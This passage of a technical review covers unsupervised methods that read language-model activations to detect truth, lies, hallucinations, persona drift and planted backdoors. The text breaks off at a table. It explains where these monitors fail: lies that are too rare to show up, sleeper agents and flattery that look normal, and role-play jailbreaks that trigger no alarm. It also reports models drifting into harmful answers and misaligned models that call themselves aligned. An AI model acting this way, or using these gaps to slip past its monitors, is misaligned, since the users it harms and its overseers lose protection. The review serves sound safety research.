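3. Which of them the method returns depends on how prominent each one is in the activations, and this varies with the model, the prompt and the details of the fitting.
4. There is no general reason for the model's knowledge to be the most prominent.

If all four hold, high accuracy on a benchmark means only that truth happened to be prominent in that benchmark, and the method may find something other than truth on another dataset.

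For PCA, the second premise is obvious. Anything that makes the differences vary will do. For CCS it needs an argument, because Burns and colleagues had motivated the method by saying that few features besides truth behave consistently under negation. Farquhar and colleagues prove that every yes-or-no feature of the questions can do so. Take any such feature h, for example whether the question contains the letter k, with h equal to 1 or 0. Define a probe by p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h. The consistency term is then [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0, and the confidence term is zero because one of the two probabilities is always 0. The probe has the lowest possible loss and classifies questions by the letter k. A further theorem states that any probe can be transformed, without changing its loss, into one that produces an arbitrary classification. (It applies to a symmetrised version of the loss, which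 Farquhar and colleagues also used in their experiments.)

These theorems do not prove that CCS would learn such a probe. CCS uses a linear function of the activations, and there may be no linear function that picks out the letter k. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and ran experiments to find out what the methods return in practice.

In one experiment, each prompt asked whether a film review was positive or negative and ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Without the added words, PC1 of the differences classified the reviews well on the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. With them, its accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, but it distinguished "Banana" prompts from "Shed" prompts with high accuracy. CCS results varied with the random starting point, and many runs distinguished the two added words with 100% accuracy.

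Both versions of a prompt contain the same added word, but subtraction removes its effect along with the topic's only if the parts of an activation simply add up. If the word "positive" affects the activation differently when "Banana" follows than when "Shed" follows, normalisation removes only the average of the two effects. The remainder has one sign for "Banana" and the other for "Shed", just as zᵢu has a different sign for each right answer.

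In a more natural version, the prompt said that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, again chosen at random. PC1 then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a plot of the first three components, the prompts formed two main groups by Alice's opinion, with subgroups by the actual sentiment.

The additive model predicts this pattern. If agreement with Alice adds a vector v and disagreement subtracts it, the differences become 2zᵢu + 2aᵢv, where aᵢ is 1 or −1 depending on her opinion. Her opinions are random, so if u and v are at right angles, PC1 points along whichever is longer. Even if v is only slightly longer than u, accuracy on the reviews drops to chance, although the model represents their sentiment as clearly as before. A logistic probe trained with labels worked well in all the experiments, which is consistent with this.

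In the implied-opinion experiment, the task was to identify the topic of a text. Worked examples showed Alice answering correctly except when the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. The final question did not state her answer. Almost half the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answers on texts about companies, while PCA mostly stayed accurate. But the plot of PCA's components had four distinct clusters, one for each combination of topic and opinion, so a somewhat stronger contrast might have been enough to align PC1 with Alice's opinion.

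Ordinary changes of wording can affect PC1's accuracy. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, PC1 had poor accuracy with a plain prompt. It did better when the prompt included an instruction to interpret each question literally, whether or not the instruction was addressed to a professor. This instruction does not change which answers are true. The effect was less systematic in the other two models.

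Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS and PCA agreed on individual questions more often than two independent methods with the same accuracies would. PCA does not use consistency under negation, so most of CCS's success probably comes from the contrast pairs. The objection therefore applies to both methods.

### Replies to the objection

The distractions were arguably contrived. The prompt with Alice's stated opinion also said that she was an expert and that everyone agreed with her and always copied her answers, then asked for an opinion. A model that predicts text should predict that the speaker will repeat what Alice said, so it is unsurprising that her opinion dominated the activations. T5-FLAN-XXL, which was trained to follow instructions, gave a similarly clear result only when the prompt stated her opinion several times.

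It is also unclear what PC1 tracked. Farquhar and colleagues point out that it may have tracked only whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt. If so, the experiment is not evidence that the model represents a character's beliefs. It still supports the objection, because a match between two words has even less to do with knowledge than a character's belief does.

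Others hope to strengthen the criterion by requiring consistency under "and" and "or" as well as negation. Knowledge has this extra structure, so the requirement would exclude features such as "Banana". Farquhar and colleagues expect this to fail because a model trained on internet text has to predict what many kinds of people will write. The beliefs of a political party or a religious group are mostly consistent too, so they could also meet the stronger criterion. Burns has suggested that there may be only a few such truth-like features, so that people could list them and identify the model's own knowledge among them, but Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. Neither side has counted these features, and the number may well differ between models.

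In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) addressed the complaint about contrived prompts by testing PC1 of contrast pairs, CCS and several other methods on more realistic data with Llama 3.1. The effect of a distraction evidently depended on its prominence. When they added a character's agreement to one of two solutions to a school maths problem, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation changed it by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2.

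The test on political statements contained a natural distraction, because the statements varied in whether they leaned left or right as well as in whether they were true. Although the prompt asked for factual correctness, the answers from PC1 and nearly all the other methods matched political leaning better than truth. This is probably the best evidence for the objection, because people would want to use a truth detector on data of this kind.

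The exception was a weighted combination of the first 128 or 256 principal components. Canavan and colleagues weighted each component either by its agreement with the others or by how well it did on an easy labelled task, judging which of two numbers is larger. These combinations avoided the distraction on the political statements, but not in a test that asked whether online comments were sexually explicit. In that test, their answers followed toxicity about as much as explicitness, or more. These results give some support to listing candidate features and choosing among them, but a few easy labels did not make the choice reliable.

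They also varied the balance of the training data. Under the additive model, PC1 should lose the signal if all the training solutions are wrong, because normalisation then removes truth along with the final word. But PC1 worked at least as well with such a set as with a balanced one. The model may have represented some of the wrong solutions as right, so that its representation of truth varied even though the labels did not. PC1 got significantly worse when all the training solutions were right.

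The more realistic task was to spot malicious sequences of computer commands. With a training set that was 99% or 100% safe, no unsupervised method had an AUROC above 0.75. A probe trained only on the number comparisons reached 0.87 on the larger of two models but 0.67 on the smaller. Canavan and colleagues report in a post about the same work, *3 challenges and 2 hopes for the safety of unsupervised elicitation*, that results were already low on balanced data, partly because of prominent features such as answer length.

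They also stress that such a failure could go unnoticed. People would use an unsupervised method when they have no labels, and without labels they cannot tell whether PC1 separates true from false or left from right.

Labels do not entirely solve the problem either. They record what people believe, so a probe trained on them may learn to predict human judgement. When people are wrong, their judgement differs from the knowledge encoded in the model. Farquhar and colleagues accept this and leave open which of the two problems is harder.

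### HaloScope

Contrast pairs require questions with two possible answers, but most model output is free text. Du, Xiao and Li (2024) proposed *HaloScope*, a method for free text that uses a large collection of a model's past answers. Some of these will be hallucinations (fluent but false statements), but nobody has to label which ones.

1. Record the activation fᵢ at the last token of each question and answer, and subtract the average.
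2. Compute the top k singular vectors v₁, …, v_k of the resulting matrix, which are its first k principal components, with singular values σ₁, …, σ_k.
3. Score each answer by ζᵢ = (1/k) Σ σⱼ(fᵢ·vⱼ)², summed over j = 1 to k.
4. Guess that answers with a score above a threshold T are false and the others true.
5. Train a small neural network to predict these guesses from the activations, and use it on new answers.

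The first three steps closely resemble the search for poisoned images. The same variance condition applies, so they work only if false answers are fairly common or the mean shift is large.

On TruthfulQA, with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 chat model, HaloScope had an AUROC of 0.786. The next-best method without labels, a version of CCS trained on the model's own answers, scored 0.680. A classifier trained on labels for the whole collection scored 0.810. HaloScope also led on three other datasets, with AUROCs between 0.764 and 0.940.

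Du and colleagues' final classifier did better on all four datasets than the score ζ used directly as the detector. Training on the guesses plausibly improves on them because wrong guesses can shorten the difference between the average activations of answers above and below the threshold without changing its direction. Suppose that a share a of the answers above the threshold are false, and a share b of those below it. If the guesses are otherwise unrelated to the activations, the two averages differ by (a − b)Δ, where Δ is the mean shift from true to false answers. Squaring the projections helps because answers from both ends of a background direction end up in the same group and roughly cancel out.

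HaloScope does use some labels. Du and colleagues chose the layer, the number of components k and the threshold T on a validation set of 100 labelled answers. The test questions were separate, so this does not inflate the test results, but 100 labels may be enough to train a simple probe. Llorente-Saguer's difference-of-means direction for harmful requests stopped improving at about 50 examples of each kind. Detecting truthfulness may take more, but it makes sense to compare HaloScope with a probe trained on the same 100 answers as well as one trained on the full labelled set.

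The gap between 0.786 and 0.810 is also too small to mean much. The test set had about 204 of TruthfulQA's 817 questions, so an AUROC near 0.79 has a standard error of about 0.03. HaloScope scored 0.764 on a different random split and 0.730 with 400 unlabelled answers instead of 512.

### Re-evaluations in 2025 and 2026

Researchers need to know which answers are false to test any of these detectors, but checking thousands by hand takes a lot of work. Du and colleagues counted an answer as true if the program BLEURT rated it similar enough to a reference answer. When they repeated the test with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap in wording, HaloScope's AUROC on TruthfulQA fell modestly to 0.742. Some other detectors' scores changed much more. The score of a detector based on how similar several sampled answers are rose from 0.557 to 0.678. The score for perplexity, which is higher when the model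 assigns lower probabilities to the words of its own answer, fell from 0.568 to 0.426.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared ROUGE and a language model judge with human verdicts on 200 answers, chosen to include many on which two automatic methods disagreed. The judge matched the human verdicts far better. The study then tested several detectors that need no labels against both ROUGE's labels and the judge's. On one dataset, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.852 with ROUGE labels and 0.584 with the judge's. The reported drop of 45.9% is relative to the lower figure; relative to the original score, it is 31%. EigenScore, which uses the eigenvalues of the activations of several sampled answers, fell from 0.873 to 0.669.

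Length seems to be part of the cause. A long answer shares a smaller proportion of its words with a short reference, so it tends to get a low ROUGE score and be labelled false even when it is correct. *The Illusion of Progress* reports that simple measures of answer length matched or beat some sophisticated detectors. Activations also commonly vary with length, so a leading component that tracks length could appear to detect truth when tested against ROUGE labels. The paper did not test HaloScope, but it found similar weaknesses in other measures of similarity to a reference, so BLEURT labels may not be reliable either. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2025) found weak or no correlation between automatic measures of hallucination on TruthfulQA.

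HaloScope did poorly in a later comparison that used a model as judge. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on answers from four newer models. Two of HaloScope's three developers took part in the study. The table gives average AUROCs over the study's question-answering datasets. SAPLMA is a probe trained with labels, and MIND trains a classifier on activations without human labels.

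| Model | HaloScope | CCS | Perplexity | MIND | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.606 | 0.555 | 0.760 | 0.775 | 0.810 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.609 | 0.538 | 0.712 | 0.784 | 0.760 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.592 | 0.582 | 0.666 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 0.566 | 0.617 | 0.672 | 0.783 | 0.740 |

Du and colleagues found that HaloScope beat perplexity on all four datasets. In Li and colleagues' tests, perplexity beat HaloScope on all four models, by 7 to 15 percentage points, and it needs no access to activations. The comparison is inexact because Li and colleagues used different models and mostly different datasets, and by default averaged activations over the answer, whereas Du and colleagues used the last token. But a method meant for unlabelled output from any model should still work despite these differences. MIND came close to the labelled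 probe or beat it, which suggests that the lack of labels is not the main obstacle. Activations can support a good detector without human labels if the training signal comes from something other than the leading components.

*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) suggests why those components do badly. The study recorded activations from three models given questions with a true or false answer already attached. A logistic probe separated the two kinds with an average AUROC of 0.952, compared with 0.606 for HaloScope and 0.537 for CCS. Removing the direction of the mean shift between true and false answers reduced detection to chance, yet that direction accounted for less than 3% of the activations' total variance.

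Most of that 3% was also background variance. The true and false averages lay 1.2 to 1.6 standard deviations apart along the direction. With two groups of equal size, a gap of c standard deviations adds c²/4 times the background variance, or 0.36 to 0.64 times here. The difference between true and false answers therefore made up at most about two-fifths of the variance along that direction, or roughly 1% of the total. PC1 would capture this difference only if no topic, format or turn of phrase accounted for more variance.

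When Lee and colleagues used labels to train a probe on the first 100 components, it reached 0.929. The leading components therefore contained most of the signal, but finding how to combine them required labels.

These figures apply to answers that the model read, whereas HaloScope is meant for answers that the model wrote. In a small trial by Lee and colleagues, the direction from the attached answers had an AUROC of 0.477, about chance, on answers that a Qwen model had generated. The low share of variance may therefore not hold for generated answers, for which the OpenHalDet results are better evidence.

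### Errors and lies

Even a perfect detector of false answers would not be a detector of deception. An answer is false if it conflicts with the facts, whereas Farquhar and colleagues call a model dishonest if its output contradicts knowledge encoded in the model. A model can therefore be honest and give a false answer, or dishonest and give a true one.

| | The model represents the answer as true | The model represents the answer as false |
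|---|---|---|
| The answer is true | Correct and honest | Dishonest, but correct by accident |
| The answer is false | Honest mistake | Lie |

A model that repeats a popular misconception it has learned is making an honest mistake. The HaloScope experiments label answers by comparing them with references, so honest mistakes and lies get the same label. Nearly all the false answers in such a test are probably honest mistakes, since nobody gave the models a reason to deceive. A detector fitted to these answers may respond to uncertainty or unfamiliar subjects, so it could miss a lie about something the model knows well.

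Contrast pairs are better suited to detecting lies. If PC1 of the differences reliably indicated which answer the model represents as true, a mismatch with the model's stated answer would indicate a lie. Burns and colleagues had this use in mind, and give the example of a model trained to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players gain by misleading one another. But they did not test their method on lying, because they knew of no suitable test at the time. They also note that the method would work only if the model can judge whether a statement is true and does so while processing it.

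An unlabelled method may find the most prominent feature in the activations instead of truth, and this problem is especially serious when the model deceives someone. Such a model probably represents what is true, what the person believes and what it is about to say. Each of these features takes opposite values for a statement and its negation, and they differ on exactly the questions the model lies about. If those questions are a small part of the data, the three features are nearly identical across it, and an unlabelled method has little information to distinguish them.

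Rare false answers are also harder to detect with a method like HaloScope, which looks for the false answers themselves. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are honest mistakes and 0.1% are lies. By the mixture formula, a mean shift of a given length adds 160 times as much variance for the mistakes as for the lies. The lies would have to be nearly 13 times as far from the other answers as the mistakes are to be equally visible in the leading components.

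## Personas and components computed from averaged activations

Subtracting one member of a contrast pair from the other removes the background variance they share, and averaging is another way to remove it. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) averaged activations over hundreds of responses before running PCA. They found that PC1 roughly measured how far a chat model was from its usual persona, the helpful Assistant that developers train it to be. They call movement away from this persona "persona drift" and suggest monitoring deployed models for it as a sign that something is going wrong.

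### Several hundred roles

The study used three open-weight chat models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers listed 275 roles, including *consultant*, *gamer*, *ghost* and *hive*.

1. Write five system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation) for each role, and 240 questions that different characters would answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work.
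2. Have the model answer every question under every system prompt, which gives 1,200 responses per role.
3. Have another language model judge whether each response plays the role fully, somewhat (the model still identifies as an AI) or not at all. Discard the last group.
4. Average the middle-layer activations over all tokens of the "fully" responses for each role, and separately over those of the "somewhat" responses. A role needs at least ten responses in one of the two groups.
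5. Subtract the mean of these role vectors and run PCA on them.

This produced 448 role vectors for Gemma, 463 for Qwen and 377 for Llama. Explaining 70% of the variance among them took 4, 8 and 19 components respectively.

### What averaging removes

Suppose roles differ along one direction, with variance 1, and single responses differ by topic along a perpendicular direction, with variance 100. PCA on single responses would return the topic direction as PC1. Averaging n independent responses per role cuts the topic variance to 100/n but leaves the variance between roles unchanged, because every response contains its role's contribution.

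| Responses averaged per role | Variance from role | Variance from topic | PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | topic |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | topic |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | tie |
| 1,200 | 1 | 0.08 | role |

Asking every role the same questions helps too. If every response is kept, the average topic is the same for all roles, and centring removes it. But the judge discards different responses for different roles, so some topic variance remains. In the example, topic would be PC1 again if more than about 9% of the role vectors were averaged from only ten responses each, on random topics, and the rest from 1,200.

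Averaging reduces only what varies between a role's responses. A pirate's vocabulary appears in nearly every answer, so averaging doesn't reduce that style in the role vector. Lu and colleagues ran the Gemma chat model's responses through the base model and got nearly the same components, with a cosine of 0.93 between the two PC1s. They infer that the axis probably exists before chat training. But both models processed the same text, so we would expect similar components even if the role vectors mostly reflected writing style.

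Steering is better evidence that the direction involves more than style. The researchers tested 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as *debugger*. The models normally play these roles while still identifying as an AI. When the researchers pushed activations away from the Assistant, all three models took on other identities more often. For example, Qwen, playing an economist, said it was born in São Paulo.

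Averaging also makes the groups look more separate than their single responses are. If two roles' means are 2 units apart on PC1, and single responses vary around each role's mean with a standard deviation of 2, then averages of 1,200 independent responses have a standard deviation of 0.06 and almost never overlap. A monitor has to score single responses, or at best a single conversation, and a single response from the higher role outscores one from the lower role only 76% of the time.

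The components of persona space accounted for 19.4 to 33.6% of the variance in 18,777 ordinary chat responses, depending on the model. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects content and syntax. PC1 alone must account for less than all the components together, so PCA on unaveraged chat activations could easily rank a different direction first.

### The Assistant end of PC1

Roles such as *evaluator*, *reviewer* and *consultant* were at one end of PC1, and roles such as *bard*, *ghost* and *leviathan* were at the other. The order of the roles was very similar in the three models, with correlations above 0.92. The researchers then projected the models' default responses, given without a role, onto the components. On a scale from 0 to 1 spanning all the roles, the default was 0.03 from the nearer end of PC1, compared with 0.27 to 0.50 on the next nine components.

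Lu and colleagues also computed a direct contrast, which they call the Assistant Axis, by subtracting the average of the fully role-playing vectors from the average default activation. Its cosine with PC1 was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model and above 0.60 at every layer. These values are very high for a space with thousands of dimensions, but at a cosine of 0.71, only about half of one vector's squared length lies along the other.

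PC1's meaning depends partly on which role vectors go into the PCA. The 275 roles can produce at most 275 "fully" vectors, so at least 27% of the vectors for Llama, 39% for Gemma and 41% for Qwen must come from responses in which the model still identified as an AI. By the mixture formula, groups of that size add nearly the maximum variance possible for a given difference between group means. The procedure may therefore have helped make the difference between "still an AI" and "fully in character" the leading component.

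PC1 is also less dependable than the contrast. In Llama 3.1 70B, an earlier model, the default responses did not lie at one end of PC1, so Lu and colleagues recommend the contrast vector and used it for most of their experiments. The abstract of the ICML conference version of *The Assistant Axis* no longer describes the axis as the leading component. PCA helped by suggesting which contrast to compute. Computing it requires no labels, since anyone can record a model's responses with and without a role prompt.

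### Drift over a conversation

To see whether models leave the Assistant persona without being told to, Lu and colleagues simulated conversations of up to 15 turns about coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. For each subject they generated 100 conversations between a target model and another language model playing the user. They repeated this with three different models as the user.

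The target models stayed near the Assistant end in coding conversations and, for the most part, in writing conversations. They drifted away in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. Gemma also drifted in some writing tasks, probably because users asked for particular creative voices, while Llama drifted most in philosophy. Results for projections onto PC1 were similar. The published curves average each turn over many conversations, so they do not show how often a single coding conversation scores as low as a typical therapy one.

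The model's position on the axis mostly follows the latest user message, although the word "drift" suggests a gradual build-up. The researchers used vectors representing the meaning of about 15,000 user messages per model to predict where the next response would fall on the axis. The message alone explained 53 to 77% of the variance in position, but only about 10% of the variance in the change from the previous response. Requests for checklists, technical explanations or edits kept the model near the Assistant end, while emotional disclosures and demands that the model describe its inner experience moved it away. A classifier that sees only the user's text could therefore reproduce much of the signal.

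Short simulated chats may also make coding look more stable than it is. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions with coding agents, one of them 9,643 steps long. They copied the state of a session at several points and asked an unrelated question, such as which programming language the model liked best. On a 0 to 3 scale of how Assistant-like the answers were, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower after a real session than after filler text of the same length. The drop often appeared early and did not build up steadily. The study measured answers rather than activations, and the typical change was a harmless drift in manner, such as naming Python instead of saying that the model had no preferences.

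### Position and harmful answers

Lu and colleagues tested the link to unsafe output with two-turn conversations. In the first turn, the model played one of the 275 roles and answered one of ten harmless questions. In the second, it got one of 440 harmful questions, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack. For each of the 2,750 opening turns, the researchers compared its position on the axis with the share of the 440 questions that got a harmful answer.

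The further the opening turn was from the Assistant, the higher the rate of harmful answers tended to be, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Position therefore explains 15 to 27% of the variation in this rate. It would explain less of the variation between single answers, because averaging over 440 questions removes much of the chance. Much of the remaining variation depends on the role itself. *Angel* and *demon* were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave harmful answers more often. Opening turns near the Assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers.

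An intervention supports a causal link. Activation capping leaves an activation h alone unless its position along the axis v is below a limit τ, and otherwise moves it up to that limit:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0), with v of length 1.

The researchers applied this capping at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, and tested it on 1,100 prompts that tell the model to play someone willing to help with harm. Without capping, such prompts had produced harmful responses 65 to 89% of the time across the three models. Capping cut the rate by nearly 60% with little or no loss on tests of ability. Capping along PC1 was less effective.

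In simulated case studies, drift also came with harm the user hadn't asked for. Llama gradually came to present itself as a distressed user's special companion, then endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, it recognised the signs of distress and suggested contact with other people.

### False alarms on harmless role-play

The axis measures how far the model has moved from the Assistant character, and most such moves are harmless. A user who asks for a bedtime story told by a ghost, or a language lesson with a rude waiter, is asking the model to move away from the Assistant end of the axis. A screen with a fixed threshold would therefore flag harmless personas along with harmful ones.

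In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) describe in more detail what drift may consist of. They decomposed the activations of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 into many features and checked their main findings on a Llama model. One set of features, which they call Immersive Simulation Mode, distinguishes both role-play and story-writing from ordinary Assistant responses. It sometimes switches on in a default chat when the user expresses strong emotion, and the model then becomes theatrical. This happened at once in Gemma and over several turns in Llama. Danilov and colleagues regard it as a counterpart of drift along the Assistant Axis. If they are right, a low score on that axis partly reflects immersion, which can occur in a novelist's chat as well as a dangerous one.

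Even a perfect drift detector would then raise many false alarms. If 5% of conversations involve fiction, role-play or a distressed user, and one in 1,000 turns harmful, a screen that flags all of the first group raises at least 50 alarms per 1,000 conversations, of which at most one is correct. The limit that worked for capping would be even worse as an alarm threshold, because it was close to the average position of default Assistant responses and roughly half of those would fall below it.

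*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) computed vectors from distant roles to the Assistant in many languages. Their cosine with the English Assistant Axis was 0.725 for languages with a lot of training text and 0.604 for those with little. The vectors for the second group were also half as long. A threshold set on English conversations may therefore not suit a user who writes in a language with little training text.

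These objections matter less if the response to an alarm is mild. When the score is low, an operator could send a conversation with a distressed user to a more careful model. The operator could also switch the alarm off where the user has openly asked for role-play, but switching it off would also exempt jailbreaks that work through role-play.

### Unsafe answers from the default persona

A model can also do harm without leaving its usual character. In one case study, Qwen was told to play a broker of inside information. It started far from the Assistant and answered unethical questions freely, then returned to the Assistant range after several requests for ordinary explanations. When the user next asked how to obtain a fake passport, Qwen refused in only half of the repeated runs. In the capping experiment, about 40% of the harmful responses remained even though capping held activations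 at or above a typical Assistant position in the capped layers.

Several of the behaviours discussed earlier would probably look normal on the axis. Anthropic's sleeper agent misbehaves on coding requests, a kind of request that keeps a model near the Assistant end. Confident false answers to factual questions also fit the Assistant persona. Flattery fits it too, up to a point, because the Assistant is supposed to be supportive.

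Models trained on harmful data can also keep describing themselves as the Assistant does. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) found that some models fine-tuned on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, gave harmful answers while identifying as a fully aligned AI system. The study did not measure their position on the Assistant Axis, so they might still have scored low on it. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) studied a different direction, which represents a misaligned persona. In Qwen2.5 models, low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small addition to the weights, moved activations towards that direction, while full fine-tuning moved them away.

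The results also do not cover the models that most people now use. Lu and colleagues did not test frontier models or models trained to reason at length before answering, and they switched off Qwen's thinking mode.

### Roles chosen for the behaviour

Choosing roles with a particular behaviour in mind can produce a more relevant component. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) had the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor and a cover-up operator, and seven honest ones, such as a fact checker and an archivist. They averaged the activations from about 20 responses per character and ran PCA on the averages. PC1 separated the deceptive characters from the honest ones, with the default assistant near the honest group. Five sycophantic and five blunt characters separated in the same way.

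Mahadik and Skapars then tested these directions on ten deception and sycophancy datasets that they had not used in the fit. PC1 and the difference between the harmful and harmless averages were the two most consistent detectors among the directions that needed no training on those datasets. Learned probes also transferred better between most pairs of datasets when they used only an activation's coordinates on the first three components, though they were somewhat less accurate when trained and tested on the same dataset. Restricting a probe to a few directions plausibly helps it transfer because it can fit fewer accidental features of the training set.

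The method is unsupervised only in the sense that PCA receives no labels. Someone has still chosen characters of two opposite kinds in nearly equal numbers, which makes the contrast between them easier for PCA to find. The deceptive characters also deceive because a prompt tells them to. A model that misleads people while presenting itself as an honest assistant might have activations closer to the fact checker's than to the spin doctor's.

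## Backdoor detection by principal components and by distance

Mahadik and Skapars could choose deceptive characters because they knew which behaviour they were looking for. Someone checking a model for a backdoor usually knows neither the trigger nor what it does, and has only examples of the model behaving normally. They are limited to detectors that need only a safe reference set: a PCA screen fitted only to safe examples, reconstruction error and Mahalanobis distance. All three start from the same numbers and differ only in which ones they add up and how they weight them.

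### Three detectors from one set of scores

Let a₁, …, a_d be the principal components of the safe set, each of length 1, and let vₖ be the variance of the safe activations along aₖ. The detectors use the score of a new activation x on each component k, zₖ = aₖ·(x − μ), where μ is the average of the safe activations. Because the components are perpendicular, x − μ = Σ zₖaₖ, and the squared distance from x to μ is Σ zₖ².

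- A PCA screen reads z₁, …, z_q for some small q. If it ignores direction, it uses Σ zₖ² over k ≤ q.
- Reconstruction error is Σ zₖ² over k > q, the components that the reconstruction discards.
- Squared Mahalanobis distance is Σ zₖ²/vₖ over all the components.

The first two sums add up to the total squared distance, so a PCA screen and reconstruction error built on the same q components share no terms. Mahalanobis distance uses the scores from both sums, but divides each one by the standard deviation along its component.

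The table compares three activations in an example that has two components, with variances 100 and 1, and keeps only the first. Each number in brackets is the share of safe examples that would score at least as high if safe activations followed a normal distribution.

| Activation (z₁, z₂) | Distance along PC1 | Reconstruction error | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| P (10, 0) | 10 (32%) | 0 (100%) | 1 (61%) |
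| Q (0, 5) | 0 (100%) | 25 (under 0.001%) | 5 (under 0.001%) |
| R (40, 0) | 40 (0.006%) | 0 (100%) | 4 (0.03%) |

P is twice as far from the average as Q, but only the PC1 screen ranks it higher. A threshold low enough to flag P on that screen would also flag about a third of the safe examples, because P's displacement of 10 is just one standard deviation along PC1. Q is far more unusual, and reconstruction error and Mahalanobis distance both detect it easily, but the PC1 screen gives it the most ordinary score possible. The PC1 screen can detect a displacement along PC1 without many false alarms only if the displacement is at least as large as R's, which reconstruction error misses completely.

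### The cost of looking everywhere

In two dimensions, Mahalanobis distance detects everything that either of the other two methods detects. It loses much of this advantage in a language model's activations, which have thousands of dimensions, because every component adds noise to the sum, even those that carry no signal.

Suppose that unsafe activations lie six standard deviations from the safe ones along a single component and otherwise vary in the same way. With d components, D² for safe examples has an average of d and a variance of 2d. For unsafe examples the average is d + 36 and the variance 2d + 144. Treating both as roughly normal gives

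AUROC ≈ Φ(36 / √(4d + 144)).

| Components in the sum | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 10 | over 0.99 |
| 200 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 |
| 4,096 | 0.61 |

A difference-of-means direction would separate the same two groups almost perfectly, because it measures only the component along which they differ. Mahalanobis distance combines deviations across all 4,096 dimensions, so it detects a shift of this size little better than chance.

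That calculation assumes we know the variances. In practice we estimate them, and the smallest estimates do the most damage. A component gets a very small estimated variance partly because the reference examples happened to vary little along it. New examples vary more, and dividing by too small a number turns that ordinary variation into a large distance. With n reference examples, normally distributed activations and n greater than d, the average D² of a new safe example exceeds that of the reference examples by a factor of about

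1 / (1 − d/n).

With n = 8,192 examples in d = 4,096 dimensions, new safe examples have twice the D² of the examples used for the fit. A threshold set on the examples used for the fit would therefore flag nearly all new inputs, so it has to be set on safe examples kept out of the fit. The ranking is still worse, because the gap between safe and unsafe examples, measured in standard deviations of D², is multiplied by √(1 − d/n). In the example, the AUROC falls from 0.61 to 0.58 with 8,192 examples and to about 0.52 with 4,200.

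The usual remedy, regularisation, also makes the formula usable with fewer examples than dimensions. It adds a constant c to every variance, so that each term becomes zₖ²/(vₖ + c). A tiny variance can then no longer make a term very large, but a large c hides real anomalies. With c = 10 in the two-component example, Q's score falls to 25/11, or 2.3, and about 12% of safe examples score at least as high. Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, a standard method, sets the amount of regularisation from the data. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it with a small calibration set to monitor how activations change from one layer to the next.

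Another remedy is to compute the distance within the leading principal components, where the reference set gives better estimates of the variances. This also shortens the sum, but it discards points like Q from the earlier example. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) avoids losing such points altogether by computing Mahalanobis distance on 200 components and adding the leftover residual, scaled by the smallest variance kept. This combines Mahalanobis distance with reconstruction error, and no discarded direction counts for more than the last retained one.

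A third approach is in Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They project activations onto a low-dimensional subspace, add a constant to the variances, and measure the distance to two reference groups, one of 8,000 benign instructions and one of 10,000 malicious ones. The score is the first squared distance minus the second. If both groups had the same covariance Σ, this would simplify to

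D²(benign) − D²(malicious) = 2(μ_M − μ_B)ᵀΣ⁻¹z + constant,

where z is the projected activation and μ_B and μ_M are the group averages. The squared terms, and most of the noise with them, cancel. What remains is a difference-of-means direction corrected for background variance, so the second reference group turns an anomaly detector into something close to a learned probe. It also means that the method needs labelled malicious examples.

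TrajGuard reads activations while the model writes its answer. Liu and colleagues found that the activations for jailbreak prompts often start among those for benign instructions and move towards those for malicious ones as the answer continues. If the distance score stays high for three tokens in a row, TrajGuard has a language model judge the text before it stops the answer. The whole system stopped 95% of attacks on average, with a false positive rate below 1.5%, but these figures do not measure the distance score alone.

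### SafetyNet: one backdoor found, another missed

Chaudhary and Barez (2025), in *Beyond Black-Box Obfuscation*, compared PCA and Mahalanobis detectors on language models with planted backdoors. Both detectors are part of SafetyNet, which also includes two autoencoders, neural networks trained to compress their input and rebuild it. All four detectors are trained only on benign examples. The PCA detector projects an example onto the leading components and measures its distance from the safe average there, which corresponds to the direction-free sum over k ≤ q.

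In the first version of the work, from May 2025, the researchers planted one backdoor in Llama-2 7B and a different one in Llama-3 8B. In the later version, both models have the Llama-3 backdoor, which is triggered by the word "DEPLOYMENT". The Llama-3 results are the same in both versions, but the Llama-2 results change completely. The table shows the detectors that read activations.

| Model | PCA, harmful cases flagged | PCA, AUROC | Mahalanobis, harmful cases flagged | Mahalanobis, AUROC |
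|---|---|---|---|---|
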